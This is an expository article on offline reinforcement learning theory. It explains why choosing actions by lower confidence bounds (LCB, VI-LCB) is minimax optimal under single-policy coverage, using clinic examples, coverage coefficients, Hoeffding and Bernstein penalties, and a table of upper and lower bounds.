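# Minimax optimality of confidence-bound pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

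## The problem of learning a policy from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning means choosing a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, from a fixed dataset without further interaction with the environment. Confidence-bound pessimism does this by scoring every option by a statistical lower bound on its value and taking the option with the highest score. Since 2021, researchers have proved that this method is minimax optimal, or nearly so, even when the data cover little beyond one good policy. The significance of such a theorem depends mostly on which problems it covers and what it assumes about the data.

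Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is harmless in a simulator. In medicine or education, the patients and students are part of the environment, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. They are hard to simulate accurately, and a system that experiments freely on real people can do harm, especially early on, when it knows little. Records of past decisions, however, are collected routinely.

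### Bandits and Markov decision processes

Suppose a clinic has three treatments for the same complaint. Each record holds the treatment a patient received and a score from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (full recovery). If the patients are interchangeable, choosing a treatment is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which one action must be chosen from a finite set A and each action a has an unknown mean reward r(a). The name comes from slot machines, and the literature often calls an action an "arm". In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) credit the formulation to Thompson in 1933 and its later popularity to Herbert Robbins.

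A contextual bandit adds a state s, which is what the doctor knows about the patient before choosing a treatment, such as age and blood pressure. Each state is drawn from a distribution ρ, the policy π maps each state to an action, and the reward depends on the state and the action. The treatment does not affect which patient comes next.

In a Markov decision process (MDP) the action does influence what comes next. After action a in state s, the patient yields a reward with mean r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action alone, and on nothing earlier. A drug that brings quick relief may leave the patient worse placed at the next visit, so the sensible thing to measure is the whole course of treatment. The value of a policy is

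J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the expectation runs over starting states, transitions and rewards while the doctor follows π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With rewards in [0,1] the value cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Other authors fix a horizon H instead, the number of steps after which the process stops, and add up the rewards without discounting. A programme of H visits fits that convention naturally.

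In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) treat bandits as special cases of MDPs. A contextual bandit is an MDP with γ = 0, and a plain bandit is a contextual bandit with only one state. A method that fails on bandits therefore fails on MDPs too, which is why much of the argument about pessimism uses bandits.

### The dataset and the error

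The offline dataset consists of N tuples (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action someone took, the reward and the next state. In the standard model, the pairs (s, a) come independently from a distribution μ, which the learner does not know and cannot change. At the clinic, μ reflects which patients came and what the doctors usually prescribed. Independence is a simplification, since successive visits by one patient are related. Chen and colleagues adopt it to keep the exposition simple and note that the analysis often extends to data from a single long trajectory.

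The learner uses the dataset to produce a policy π̂. Its suboptimality is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the best policy. If the three treatments have true mean scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, then choosing the middle one gives a suboptimality of 0.1. Only the final choice counts, because the patients in the records have already had their treatments. In the online version of the problem, every bad prescription made while learning counts too. Many theorems also allow another policy, called a comparator, in place of π*, which matters when the data contain nothing useful about π*.

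The dataset is random, so the suboptimality is too. Some theorems bound its average over datasets, and others bound it with high probability.

### Optimal over which class?

A rule's suboptimality on a single problem is a poor guide to its quality. "Always prescribe treatment A and ignore the records" has suboptimality zero at every clinic where A happens to be best. Theorists get around this by fixing a class of problems, where a problem means an environment together with a data distribution μ, and judging each rule by its worst result in the class. The minimax risk is the smallest worst case that any rule can achieve:

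minimax risk = inf over rules π̂ of sup over problems in the class of E[J(π*) − J(π̂)].

A proof that an algorithm is minimax optimal has two parts, an upper bound and a lower bound. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains both for readers outside the theory. The upper bound shows that the algorithm succeeds on every problem in the class with a certain amount of data. The lower bound shows that with less data, every possible algorithm fails on some problem in the class. When the bounds match, usually up to constant and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

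Minimax optimality is relative to a class of problems, and it means little if the class is badly chosen. Suppose a clinic has two treatments but records only for the first, whose mean score is 1/2. The untried treatment either always works (score 1) or never does (score 0). Both possibilities generate the same records, so any rule prescribes the untried treatment with the same probability p in both cases. Its expected score falls short of the better treatment's by (1−p)/2 if the untried treatment works and by p/2 if it doesn't. The larger of these is at least 1/4, however many records there are. Tossing a coin ignores the records and achieves 1/4, so it is exactly minimax optimal over this class of two problems.

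The class of all bandits with rewards in [0,1] and any data distribution contains the pair above, so its minimax risk is at least 1/4. No rule can lose more than 1, so every rule is minimax optimal up to a factor of four. A useful class has to exclude problems whose best action is missing from the data, and it does so through a condition on coverage.

### How far an average can be from the truth

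Hoeffding's inequality supplies the basic measure of uncertainty. Let r̂(a) be the average of n independent rewards in [0,1], all with mean r(a). Then for any t > 0,

P(|r̂(a) − r(a)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within that distance of the true mean.

This holds for one action that the analyst picked in advance. A learner compares all of them and is apt to land on whichever average is too high by luck, so it needs every interval to be right at once. The union bound takes care of that: the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Giving each action a share δ/|A| of the allowed failure, where |A| is the number of actions, leads to the interval

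r̂(a) ± √(log(2|A|/δ)/(2n)),

which holds for all actions simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The counts n differ from action to action and are themselves random, but once the treatments are fixed the rewards are still independent, so the inequality applies with the observed counts.

With three treatments and δ = 0.05, a hundred records on a treatment give an interval of ±0.155, and ten records give ±0.49. A single record gives ±1.55, which adds no information about a number already known to lie between 0 and 1. Halving the interval takes four times the data. Adding treatments widens the interval slowly because their number enters through a logarithm. With 300 treatments instead of three, and still a hundred records on each, the half-width rises only from 0.155 to 0.217.

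The failure probability δ describes the procedure for constructing the intervals, before anyone has seen the data. If the clinic could rerun its past many times, with fresh patients and the same prescribing habits, one or more of the intervals would miss its target in at most a fraction δ of the reruns. For δ = 0.05, this does not imply that treatment B's mean lies in its interval with 95% probability given these particular records, which would require a prior distribution over B's mean. It also does not imply that the treatment with the best-looking interval is the best treatment with 95% probability, because all the intervals can be correct and still overlap. A smaller δ means fewer misses but wider intervals.

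The inequality also relies on assumptions that the data may not satisfy. Suppose doctors gave B mainly to patients who were already recovering, for reasons they never recorded. The average for B then converges to the wrong value, and for any choice of δ, the interval narrows around that value as records accumulate.

### Coverage

The width of an interval depends on how often the data contain the action, and what matters for a policy is how often they contain the things that policy would do. To make this exact, let d^π(s,a) be the share of time, discounted by γ, that policy π spends in state s taking action a:

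d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a under π).

The concentrability coefficient of π is the largest ratio between this and the data distribution,

C^π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a),

with 0/0 counting as 0 and any positive number over 0 as infinity. It is never below 1, since d^π and μ both sum to one and μ cannot exceed d^π everywhere. It equals 1 when the data look exactly as if π had produced them. For the optimal policy the usual symbol is C*, and C* = 1 is the case of pure expert data.

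The ratio measures coverage of state-action pairs, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole action sequences. Jiang and Xie give the example of an MDP with one state and two actions, with data collected by choosing actions uniformly at random. A policy that always takes the first action has C^π = 2, but only one in 2^H random action sequences matches it at every step, or about one in a million for H = 20. A method that needed matching sequences would therefore need an enormous amount of data to solve an easy problem.

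In a bandit, the policy "always choose a" has C^π = 1/μ(a). Here are two clinics with 1,000 records each, taking the shares in the records as μ and δ = 0.05:

| Treatment | Clinic 1: records | C^π | Half-width | Clinic 2: records | C^π | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2.5 | 0.077 | 900 | 1.1 | 0.052 |
| B | 300 | 3.3 | 0.089 | 100 | 10 | 0.155 |
| C | 300 | 3.3 | 0.089 | 0 | infinite | none |

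Clinic 1 has all-policy coverage: the largest coefficient over all policies is 3.3, so every treatment has a usable estimate. Clinic 2 does not, because nobody there prescribed treatment C. If A is the best treatment, Clinic 2 still has single-policy coverage with C* = 1.1, and its estimate of A is more precise than Clinic 1's. The coefficient divides the effective sample size, so a thousand records with C^π = 10 give as much information about the policy's action as a hundred records of that action.

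Whether Clinic 2 is well placed depends on which treatment is best, which is what it is trying to find out. If C is best, C* is infinite, and the clinic can be expected to do only about as well as A or B. C* therefore depends on the unknown problem and cannot be determined from the dataset alone. In an MDP, even the coefficient of a given policy is generally inaccessible, as Jiang and Xie note, because d^π depends on the unknown transitions.

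### The earlier requirement

Before about 2020, guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset were mostly of two kinds. The first was for imitation learning from expert data, which copies the recorded behaviour and does about as well as the expert. The second was for methods meant to improve on the recorded behaviour, and the standard assumption was all-policy coverage, which requires the largest C^π over all policies to be finite and preferably small. Rémi Munos used this assumption in 2007, and Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang were still using it in 2019. The weaker condition on C* alone was already known, but according to Rashidinejad and colleagues it sufficed only for some online algorithms, which collect new data as they run.

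Earlier methods needed the stronger coverage requirement because they estimated values, treated the estimates as true and chose the policy that looked best. Jiang and Xie show that the error of such a method is small if the data cover both the optimal policy and the policy the method chooses. Requiring coverage of the optimal policy is reasonable. But the chosen policy depends on the random sample, so nobody can know beforehand which one it will be, and the analysis therefore required coverage of every policy the method might choose.

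That requirement can be very demanding. Chen and Jiang's example is a tree in which a doctor picks one of |A| treatments at each of H visits, and the state is the full list of treatments so far. After the last visit there are |A|^H possible histories. Whatever the data distribution, at least one history makes up no more than 1/|A|^H of the records, and some policy reaches that history with certainty, so the largest coefficient is at least |A|^H. With three treatments and ten visits, that is 59,049. Che gives the game of Go as another case, since almost every position and move is reachable under some policy. Spreading the data evenly would technically satisfy the assumption, but the coefficient would grow with the number of positions.

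Not every large problem is this bad. When the transition probabilities factor through d features of the state and action, some data distribution keeps the largest coefficient at or below d|A|, however many states there are. But there is no particular reason to expect a clinic's past prescriptions to follow that distribution. Chen and colleagues call uniform coverage "often unrealistic" because the learner has no control over how the data is generated. Rashidinejad and colleagues cite experiments in which the standard algorithms diverged on narrower datasets such as human demonstrations. Jiang and Xie's analysis has two conditions, and a rule based on lower confidence bounds can drop the one that requires coverage of the chosen policy.

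## Choosing the action with the highest lower bound

Suppose a clinic has one established treatment that always brings patients exactly halfway to recovery, a score of 1/2. Its doctors have also tried ten other drugs, once each. Each of these drugs cures a patient completely (a score of 1) a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing (a score of 0), so its mean score is 1/4. The greedy rule chooses the treatment with the highest average in the records. If any of the ten trials succeeded, the highest average is 1, and every later patient gets a drug that succeeded in its only trial. This happens with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%. More records of the established treatment would not help, because its average is already exactly right.

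Rashidinejad and colleagues introduce the problem with these payoffs, a sure 1/2 against a mean of 1/4, and make it precise in their Proposition 1. For any ε below 0.3 and any N of at least 500, there is a bandit with C* at most 1.1 on which the greedy rule has an expected suboptimality of at least ε. Although the best action makes up at least about 90% of the data, the greedy rule still loses a constant amount.

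The proof uses a more extreme bandit with N³ actions. The best action appears in each record with probability 1/1.1 and always gives the same reward. The other actions share the remaining probability equally, and each gives a slightly larger reward half of the time and nothing otherwise. For N = 500, there are 125 million actions and only about 45 records of bad ones, so almost certainly no bad action has two records and at least 20 have one. The chance that none of 20 such records shows a reward is about one in a million. The greedy rule picks a bad action at least 98% of the time.

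The proposition rules out a useful guarantee for the greedy rule that depends only on N and C*. It does not show that the greedy rule fails forever in a single clinic, because the number of actions grows with N. In a fixed bandit with finitely many actions, all of them in the data, the greedy rule eventually finds the best one.

The greedy rule can fail even with two actions. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The data contain N − 1 records of the good action and one of the bad. The bad action's only record is 1 or more with probability at least 0.15, and the good action's average is independently below 1 with probability 0.5. The greedy rule therefore picks the bad action with probability at least 0.075, however large N is.

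Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) argue in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that real datasets often look like this. In an MDP the options are whole policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states, while the data may come from a few similar policies. If good policies are rare and most policies have little data behind them, the policy with the highest estimate is probably a bad one whose value was overestimated by chance. This is a plausibility argument, and Buckman and colleagues accept that the greedy rule will not do its worst in every environment.

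### The rule and a three-line proof

The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them. It chooses

â = the action with the largest r̂(a) − b(a), where b(a) = √(log(2|A|/δ)/(2N(a))),

and N(a) is the number of records of action a. The penalty is the half-width of the Hoeffding interval, so each action's score is the lower end of its interval. For an action with no records, Rashidinejad and colleagues set the average to 0 and the penalty to 1.

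Suppose the clinic with eleven treatments has 1,000 records of the established one. With δ = 0.05, the established treatment scores 0.5 − 0.055 = 0.445. A drug with one record has a penalty of 1.74, so it scores at most −0.74, even if its single patient recovered fully. LCB therefore picks the established treatment regardless of how the ten trials turned out.

Caution can also lead to the wrong choice. Clinic 2 had 900 records of treatment A, 100 of B and none of C. If A averages 0.62 and B averages 0.70, their lower bounds are 0.568 and 0.545, so LCB picks A. If B really is better, this is a mistake that the greedy rule would have avoided.

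The size of that mistake has a simple limit. Suppose every interval contains its true mean, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Then

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*) = [r̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)

≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*)

≤ r(â) + 2b(a*).

The first line uses the interval of the best action a*, the second holds because â has the highest score, and the third uses the interval of â. So the suboptimality is at most 2b(a*), twice the penalty of the best action. In Clinic 2, this bound is 0.103 if A is best and 0.309 if B is best.

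The penalties of the bad actions have dropped out. An action with a single record has a very wide interval, but its lower end is still below the true mean, and that is all the third line needs. The same steps applied to the greedy rule give

r(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + b(a*) ≤ r̂(â) + b(a*) ≤ r(â) + b(a*) + b(â).

The extra term b(â) is for whichever action happened to look best in the data, and it may be very large. Requiring it to be small is the bandit version of requiring the data to cover the chosen policy as well as the optimal one.

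Pessimism changes which action is chosen only when the penalties differ between actions. If every action has the same number of records, all the penalties are equal, and LCB and the greedy rule choose the same action. Buckman and colleagues make the same point about "blind" pessimism, which subtracts one large constant from every estimate and so leaves the choice unchanged.

They also prove a more general inequality. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, let f̂(x) be any estimate of it, and let x* be the best option. The loss from choosing the option with the highest estimate is at most

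inf over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + sup over x of {f̂(x) − f(x)}.

The infimum is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low, but the supremum is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. Overestimating a single mediocre option can therefore lead to a bad choice, even though underestimating many of them does no harm. If f̂ is a lower bound on f everywhere, the supremum is at most zero and only the infimum remains. Taking x = x* and f̂ = r̂ − b gives 2b(a*) again.

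The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning theory. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) applied it to logs from systems such as search engines and ad servers, which record a user's response only to the item the system displayed. To estimate how another policy would have done, they weight each record by the probability that this policy would have made the same choice, divided by the probability that the old system made it. The estimates are precise for policies close to the old system but very noisy for policies far from it. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore minimise the estimated loss plus λ√(Var/n), a multiple of its standard error, which amounts to maximising a lower bound on reward. Buckman and colleagues describe their method as extending this idea to problems with many states. Rashidinejad and colleagues added error bounds in terms of C*, including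 lower bounds that apply to every rule.

### The rate for bandits

Turning 2b(a*) into a rate requires a bound on how many records the best action has. The average number is Nμ(a*), which is N/C*. By a Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for counts, the actual number is at least half of that except with probability exp(−N/(8C*)). Once N ≥ 8C* log(1/δ), this probability is at most δ, and so with probability at least 1 − 2δ

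r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2√(C* log(2|A|/δ)/N).

Theorem 1 of Rashidinejad and colleagues sets δ = 1/N. The loss is never more than 1, so cases where the bounds fail add at most 2/N to the average, and the expected suboptimality is of order √(C* log(2N|A|)/N). With three treatments and 1,000 records, the guarantee is about 0.20 for C* = 1.1 and 0.59 for C* = 10. The bound depends on the number of bad actions only through the logarithm, and it doesn't depend on how the data are spread over them. LCB works from the observed counts, so it can be used without knowing C*, which appears only in the analysis.

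The guarantee can be very loose for a particular problem. On the bandit from the proof of Proposition 1, with N = 500, it is about 0.48, which is larger than the greedy rule's loss of 0.3 in the proposition. Yet LCB picks the best action there almost every time, because an action with only one record gets a penalty above 3.5.

The three-line proof also works with any action a in place of the best action a*, so on the same event, r(a) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a). Clinic 2's chosen treatment is therefore at most 0.103 worse than A and at most 0.309 worse than B on that event, even if the untried treatment C would have been better than both. Rashidinejad and colleagues give the corresponding bound on the average, with the comparator's coefficient C^π in place of C*. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) gives a version of the guarantee in which each action's penalty reflects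 its own noise level.

No rule can improve on √(C*/N) by more than a constant factor when C* is at least 2. The proof, due to Rashidinejad and colleagues, compares two bandits. Treatment A has mean 1/2 in both. Treatment B makes up a share 1/C* of the data, and its mean is 1/2 − Δ in one bandit and 1/2 + Δ in the other, so any choice loses Δ in one of them. Only the roughly N/C* records of B help distinguish the bandits, and doing so reliably takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. The data are therefore insufficient when Δ is a small enough constant times √(C*/N). The condition C* ≥ 2 ensures that A also has a share of at least 1/C*, which keeps both bandits in the class.

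The factors omitted by "up to constants and logarithms" can be large. Let N = 1,000 and C* = 10, so that B has about a hundred records, and let B's mean be 0.45 or 0.55. The average of those records has a standard error of about 0.05, so even the sensible rule of choosing B when its average is above 1/2 errs about 16% of the time. Each error loses 0.05, so the expected loss is 0.16 × 0.05, or about 0.008. LCB's guarantee for the same N and C* was 0.59, roughly seventy times as much. LCB is optimal in the theorem's sense because both numbers shrink at the same rate, up to logarithms, as the data grow.

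LCB's optimality also requires N to be at least of order C*, up to logarithms, because with fewer records the best action may not appear at all. When C* is below 2, the best action has a majority of the records, and no single δ lets LCB match the best possible rate both in this range and for larger C*. Xiao and colleagues found that greedy and optimistic rules are also minimax optimal over a differently defined class.

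### More than one kind of patient

A contextual bandit with S states has S separate bandits in it, one for each kind of patient. LCB handles them one at a time: for each state s, it picks the action with the largest r̂(s,a) − b(s,a). If ρ(s) is the share of patients in state s, the coverage coefficient becomes

C* = max over s of ρ(s)/μ(s, π*(s)).

For two or more states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove an upper bound for LCB and a lower bound for every rule, and both are of order

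√(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N,

capped at 1, with extra logarithms in the upper bound. The match holds for every C* from 1 upwards, so the exception below C* = 2 disappears. (Their bounds for full MDPs match less closely.)

The term S/N comes from kinds of patient whose best treatment never appears in the data. With pure expert data and 1,000 records, a kind that makes up a tenth of all patients will almost certainly appear. A kind that makes up a millionth probably won't, but mistakes on it add almost nothing to the expected loss. Kinds with a share near 1/N add the most. Each is missing from the data about 37% of the time, and when it is missing, it can increase the loss by up to 1/N. With S states (kinds of patient), the expected loss from missing best treatments is at most (4/9)·S·C*/N. A bandit with one state has no such term, because the chance that the best action never appears is (1 − 1/C*)^N,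 which falls exponentially with N.

Proving the factor C* − 1 requires more than the 2b(a*) inequality. Applying that inequality in each state and summing gives a bound of √(SC*/N), ignoring logarithms. For expert data, where C* = 1, this is √(S/N), much worse than simple imitation achieves. The inequality is loose there because it allows a loss of 2b(a*) even in states where LCB is almost certain to choose correctly.

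Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore split the states into two groups. In the first group, the best action is at least ten times as common in the data as all the other actions together. The other actions have much larger penalties, and this difference alone makes LCB choose the best action with overwhelming probability, even if the true rewards are nearly equal. These states contribute almost nothing to the loss.

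In the second group, other actions have a substantial share, and the 2b(a*) inequality is still needed, but the group is small when C* is close to 1. By the definition of C*, the best actions make up at least 1/C* of the data across all states, leaving at most 1 − 1/C* for other actions, so the second group contains at most a fraction 10(C* − 1) of the patients. If C* = 1.02, less than 2% of the records show a wrong treatment, and at most a fifth of patients are in the second group. Summing the 2b(a*) terms over this group alone replaces C* with C* − 1, up to a constant.

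The lower bound has the same factor for a similar reason. For C* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which a fraction 2 − C* of patients have only one treatment. The remaining fraction C* − 1 fall into S kinds, each with two treatments of nearly equal value and equally many records. Each kind has about N(C*−1)/S records, too few to detect a difference in value smaller than about √(S/(N(C*−1))). Errors of that size affect a fraction C* − 1 of patients, so the average loss over all patients is about √(S(C*−1)/N).

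The two terms are equal when C* − 1 = S/N. Below that point S/N dominates and the loss falls as 1/N, and well above it the loss falls as 1/√N. The table gives the sum of the two terms for S = 50, without constants or logarithms, so the numbers are useful only for comparison with one another.

| C* | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expert data) | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
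| 1.01 | 0.072 | 0.012 | 0.0027 |
| 1.1 | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.0076 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 0.076 | 0.023 |

With a hundred times more data, the values in the expert row fall by a factor of 100, but those in the bottom row fall by a factor of only 12. Even one wrong treatment in a hundred records matters when there is enough data, since at N = 100,000 the second row is more than five times the first. The rate of Swaminathan and Joachims's bound changes in a similar way: *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that a term of order 1/n dominates the bound when the variance of the estimate is small enough.

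Although LCB behaves much like imitation on near-expert data, a clinic can't safely replace it with the simpler rule of ignoring the averages and prescribing whatever its doctors prescribed most often to each kind of patient. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for any C* strictly between 1 and 2, this rule can keep failing however large N is. If C* = 1.2, for example, there may be a kind making up nearly a fifth of patients, for whom the right treatment always works and the wrong one never does, but the wrong one has slightly more records. The most-prescribed rule gets all of these patients wrong and loses about 0.2. LCB gives the two treatments nearly equal penalties because their counts are nearly equal, so it picks the right one based on their averages, which are 1 and 0.

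The theorem's version of LCB needs a lot of data before the averages have much effect on its choices. For the proof, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of √(2000 log(2S|A|/δ)/N(s,a)). With 50 kinds of patient, three treatments and δ = 1/1,000, the penalty falls below 1 only after about 25,000 records of one treatment for one kind of patient. A clinic with 1,000 records has about 20 for each kind. Every treatment with records then scores below −30, while an untried one scores −1, because its average is set to 0 and its penalty to 1. LCB would therefore pick a treatment that nobody has tried on that kind of patient. If all three treatments have records, the penalties differ by more than the averages can, so LCB picks the treatment with the most records unless two are tied for the most.

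## Sharper rates and larger state spaces

In an MDP, LCB also has to account for an action's effect on later visits. Value iteration, the classic method for known MDPs, does this by computing V(s), the value of state s under the best choices from then on. It starts from V = 0 and repeats two steps. It sets Q(s,a) to the immediate reward plus γ times the average of V over the possible next states, and then sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a). Rashidinejad and colleagues apply this to the recorded averages and subtract a penalty in every round:

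Q(s,a) ← r̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − b(s,a),

where the sum runs over next states s′, and P̂(s′ | s,a) is the share of the records of (s,a) that lead to s′. They call the method VI-LCB. Its policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

The 2b(a*) inequality for bandits has a counterpart here. If the penalties cover the estimation errors, the loss is at most about

(2/(1−γ)) Σ d*(s) b(s,π*(s)),

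where the sum runs over states and d*(s) is the share of time the optimal policy spends in state s. This is the optimal policy's average penalty times 1/(1−γ), the effective number of visits. The penalties of actions that the optimal policy never takes have dropped out, as before.

Without constants and logarithms, Rashidinejad and colleagues' upper bound for VI-LCB and their lower bound for every rule are

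upper: √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)),

lower: √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N).

When C* is at least 2, the gap between VI-LCB's guarantee and the lower bound comes mainly from their different powers of 1−γ, rather than from the difference between C* and C*−1. The guarantee requires 1/(1−γ)² times as many records as the lower bound, which is 100 times as many for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times as many for γ = 0.99.

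Four of the five powers of 1/(1−γ) come from the penalties. Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so the penalty is proportional to 1/(1−γ), and adding up penalties over the visits contributes another such factor. Both factors are squared when moved under the square root. The fifth power comes from splitting the data. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of a fixed function, but V is not fixed if the algorithm computed it from the same records. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore divide the records into about log(N)/(1−γ) batches and use a fresh batch in each round. They say splitting is needed only for the proof, not in practice, and suggest that penalties based on variance could close the gap.

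### Variance along a path

Hoeffding's interval depends on the range of a quantity, even if the quantity rarely strays from its mean. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance σ² as well. For n independent observations in a range of length B, the average lies within

√(2σ² log(2/δ)/n) + 2B log(2/δ)/(3n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the value of the next state can be anything from 0 to 10 but has a variance of only 1. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's half-width is 0.43 and Bernstein's is 0.11. If the variance is 25, the largest possible for that range, Bernstein's interval is slightly wider than Hoeffding's.

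In an MDP, the variance can't be large at every visit. Suppose a programme has H visits with known rewards between 0 and 1, and a doctor who follows the optimal policy keeps a running forecast of one patient's total score. Each new state changes the forecast. If the forecasts are correct, the changes are uncorrelated, because a predictable change would already be in the forecast. For a given first state, the variances of these changes therefore add up to the variance of the total score, which is at most H²/4.

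With H = 20, that limit is 100. The variance at a single visit can be close to 100 if nearly everything depends on that visit's outcome, and Hoeffding penalties allow for a variance of 100 at all twenty visits, or 2,000 in total. But if the third visit determines the patient's future, little uncertainty remains at the fourth.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use this fact to bound the sum of the penalties. Suppose the data consist of K complete courses of treatment, or episodes. Let μₕ(s) be the share of episodes in which the patient is in state s at visit h and receives the optimal action, let d*ₕ(s) be the corresponding share under the optimal policy, and let σₕ²(s) be the variance of the next state's value. Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, the loss is at most a constant times

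I = Σ d*ₕ(s) √(σₕ²(s)/(K μₕ(s))),

summed over visits and states. Since μₕ(s) is at least d*ₕ(s)/C*,

I ≤ √(C*/K) Σ √(d*ₕ(s) σₕ²(s))

≤ √(C*/K) · √(HS) · √(Σ d*ₕ(s) σₕ²(s))

≤ ½ √(H³SC*/K).

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third from the H²/4 bound on the total variance. Bounding the variance at each visit by its largest possible value would give √(H⁴SC*/K), so bounding the total instead reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of H.

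The true variances are unknown, so the algorithms estimate them from the same records. Unlike Hoeffding penalties, the resulting penalties can change which action the algorithm chooses even when every action has the same number of records, because they are smaller for actions whose outcomes vary less.

### Closing the gap

Bernstein penalties remove one of the two surplus horizon factors. The other comes from splitting the data, and *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of that loss. Its algorithm first runs VI-LCB on a third of the episodes to get a rough value function V₀. It then writes the next state's value as V₀ plus a correction, V − V₀, and estimates the average of each part separately. Because V₀ comes from other episodes, the algorithm can use one batch to estimate V₀'s average for all H visits. The correction still needs a separate batch for each visit,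 but it is small, so a small batch estimates it well.

The number of episodes needed for a loss of at most ε falls from order H⁵SC*/ε² for VI-LCB to

H³SC*/ε² + H^5.5 SC*/ε.

The first term matches the lower bound, but it is the larger of the two only when ε is below H^−2.5. For H = 20, the loss must be below 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 20. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) calls the data needed to reach this range the burn-in cost and puts it at order H⁹SC* recorded visits. With H = 20, 50 states and C* = 2, this is about 50 trillion visits.

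Li and colleagues removed the burn-in requirement with a simpler algorithm, ordinary VI-LCB with Bernstein penalties. Its guarantee has the optimal rate for every ε, including losses close to the maximum. In the discounted setting, the algorithm uses all the records in every round, so the computed values depend on the same data used to update them. The proof handles this dependence with a leave-one-out argument, which compares those values with ones from a modified problem that leaves out part of the data. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement of one factor of 1/(1−γ) to reusing the data and of the other to Bernstein penalties. For H-visit programmes, the algorithm splits the data only once. It uses one half of the episodes to determine how many records to keep for each state and visit, then draws those records from the other half.

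Yin and Wang use the quantity I to measure how hard an individual problem is, which is more precise than taking the worst case over all problems with the same C*. If the same treatment in the same state always has the same result, all the variances are zero and the loss falls as 1/K instead of 1/√K. If only a few of the H visits have uncertain outcomes, only those visits contribute to I. If the next state depends on neither the current state nor the treatment, no visit has long-term consequences, the variances are at most 2, and another factor of H disappears.

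Their bound also has a remainder of order H³/(K d_min), where d_min is the smallest nonzero probability of any state-action pair at any visit in the data. A treatment that doctors gave to one patient in 10,000 can make this remainder very large, even if the optimal policy never uses that treatment. Li and colleagues prove a version whose remainder depends on SC* instead of d_min.

Yin and Wang also give a lower bound for individual problems. For any problem, they find an alternative such that every rule loses at least about I·√(d_min/H) on one of the two. They attribute the extra factor of √(d_min/H) to technical reasons, but with H = 20 and d_min = 0.001 it makes the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 140. The leading term of Li and colleagues' bound matches this lower bound only if one ignores that factor, though they describe it as matching.

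The table gives suboptimality bounds without constants or logarithmic factors. N is the number of single records and K is the number of episodes. Li and colleagues use C′, a variant of C*.

| Work | Setting | Penalty | Upper bound | Lower bound for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | discounted | Hoeffding | √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |
| Li and colleagues | discounted | Bernstein | √(SC′/((1−γ)³N)) | √(SC′/((1−γ)³N)) |
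| Xie and colleagues | H visits | Hoeffding | √(H⁵SC*/K) | √(H³SC*/K) for C* ≥ 2 |
| Xie and colleagues | H visits | Bernstein, with V₀ | √(H³SC*/K) + H^5.5 SC*/K | √(H³SC*/K) for C* ≥ 2 |
| Li and colleagues | H visits | Bernstein | √(H³SC′/K) | √(H³SC′/K) |
| Yin and Wang | H visits, one problem | Bernstein | I + H³/(K d_min) | I·√(d_min/H) |

Letting the learner experiment may not reduce the number of episodes it needs. Xie and colleagues consider a learner that can run new episodes with any policy and also knows a reference policy with coefficient C* ≥ 2. In the worst case it needs on the order of H³S·min(C*, A)/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions. Their hard example contains about HS separate bandits. In each bandit, the reference policy narrows the possible best actions to min(C*, A) but doesn't distinguish among them, so the learner has to try them all. If C* is at most A,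 collecting data with the reference policy and then learning offline is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, at least for small ε.

### What the matching bounds leave open

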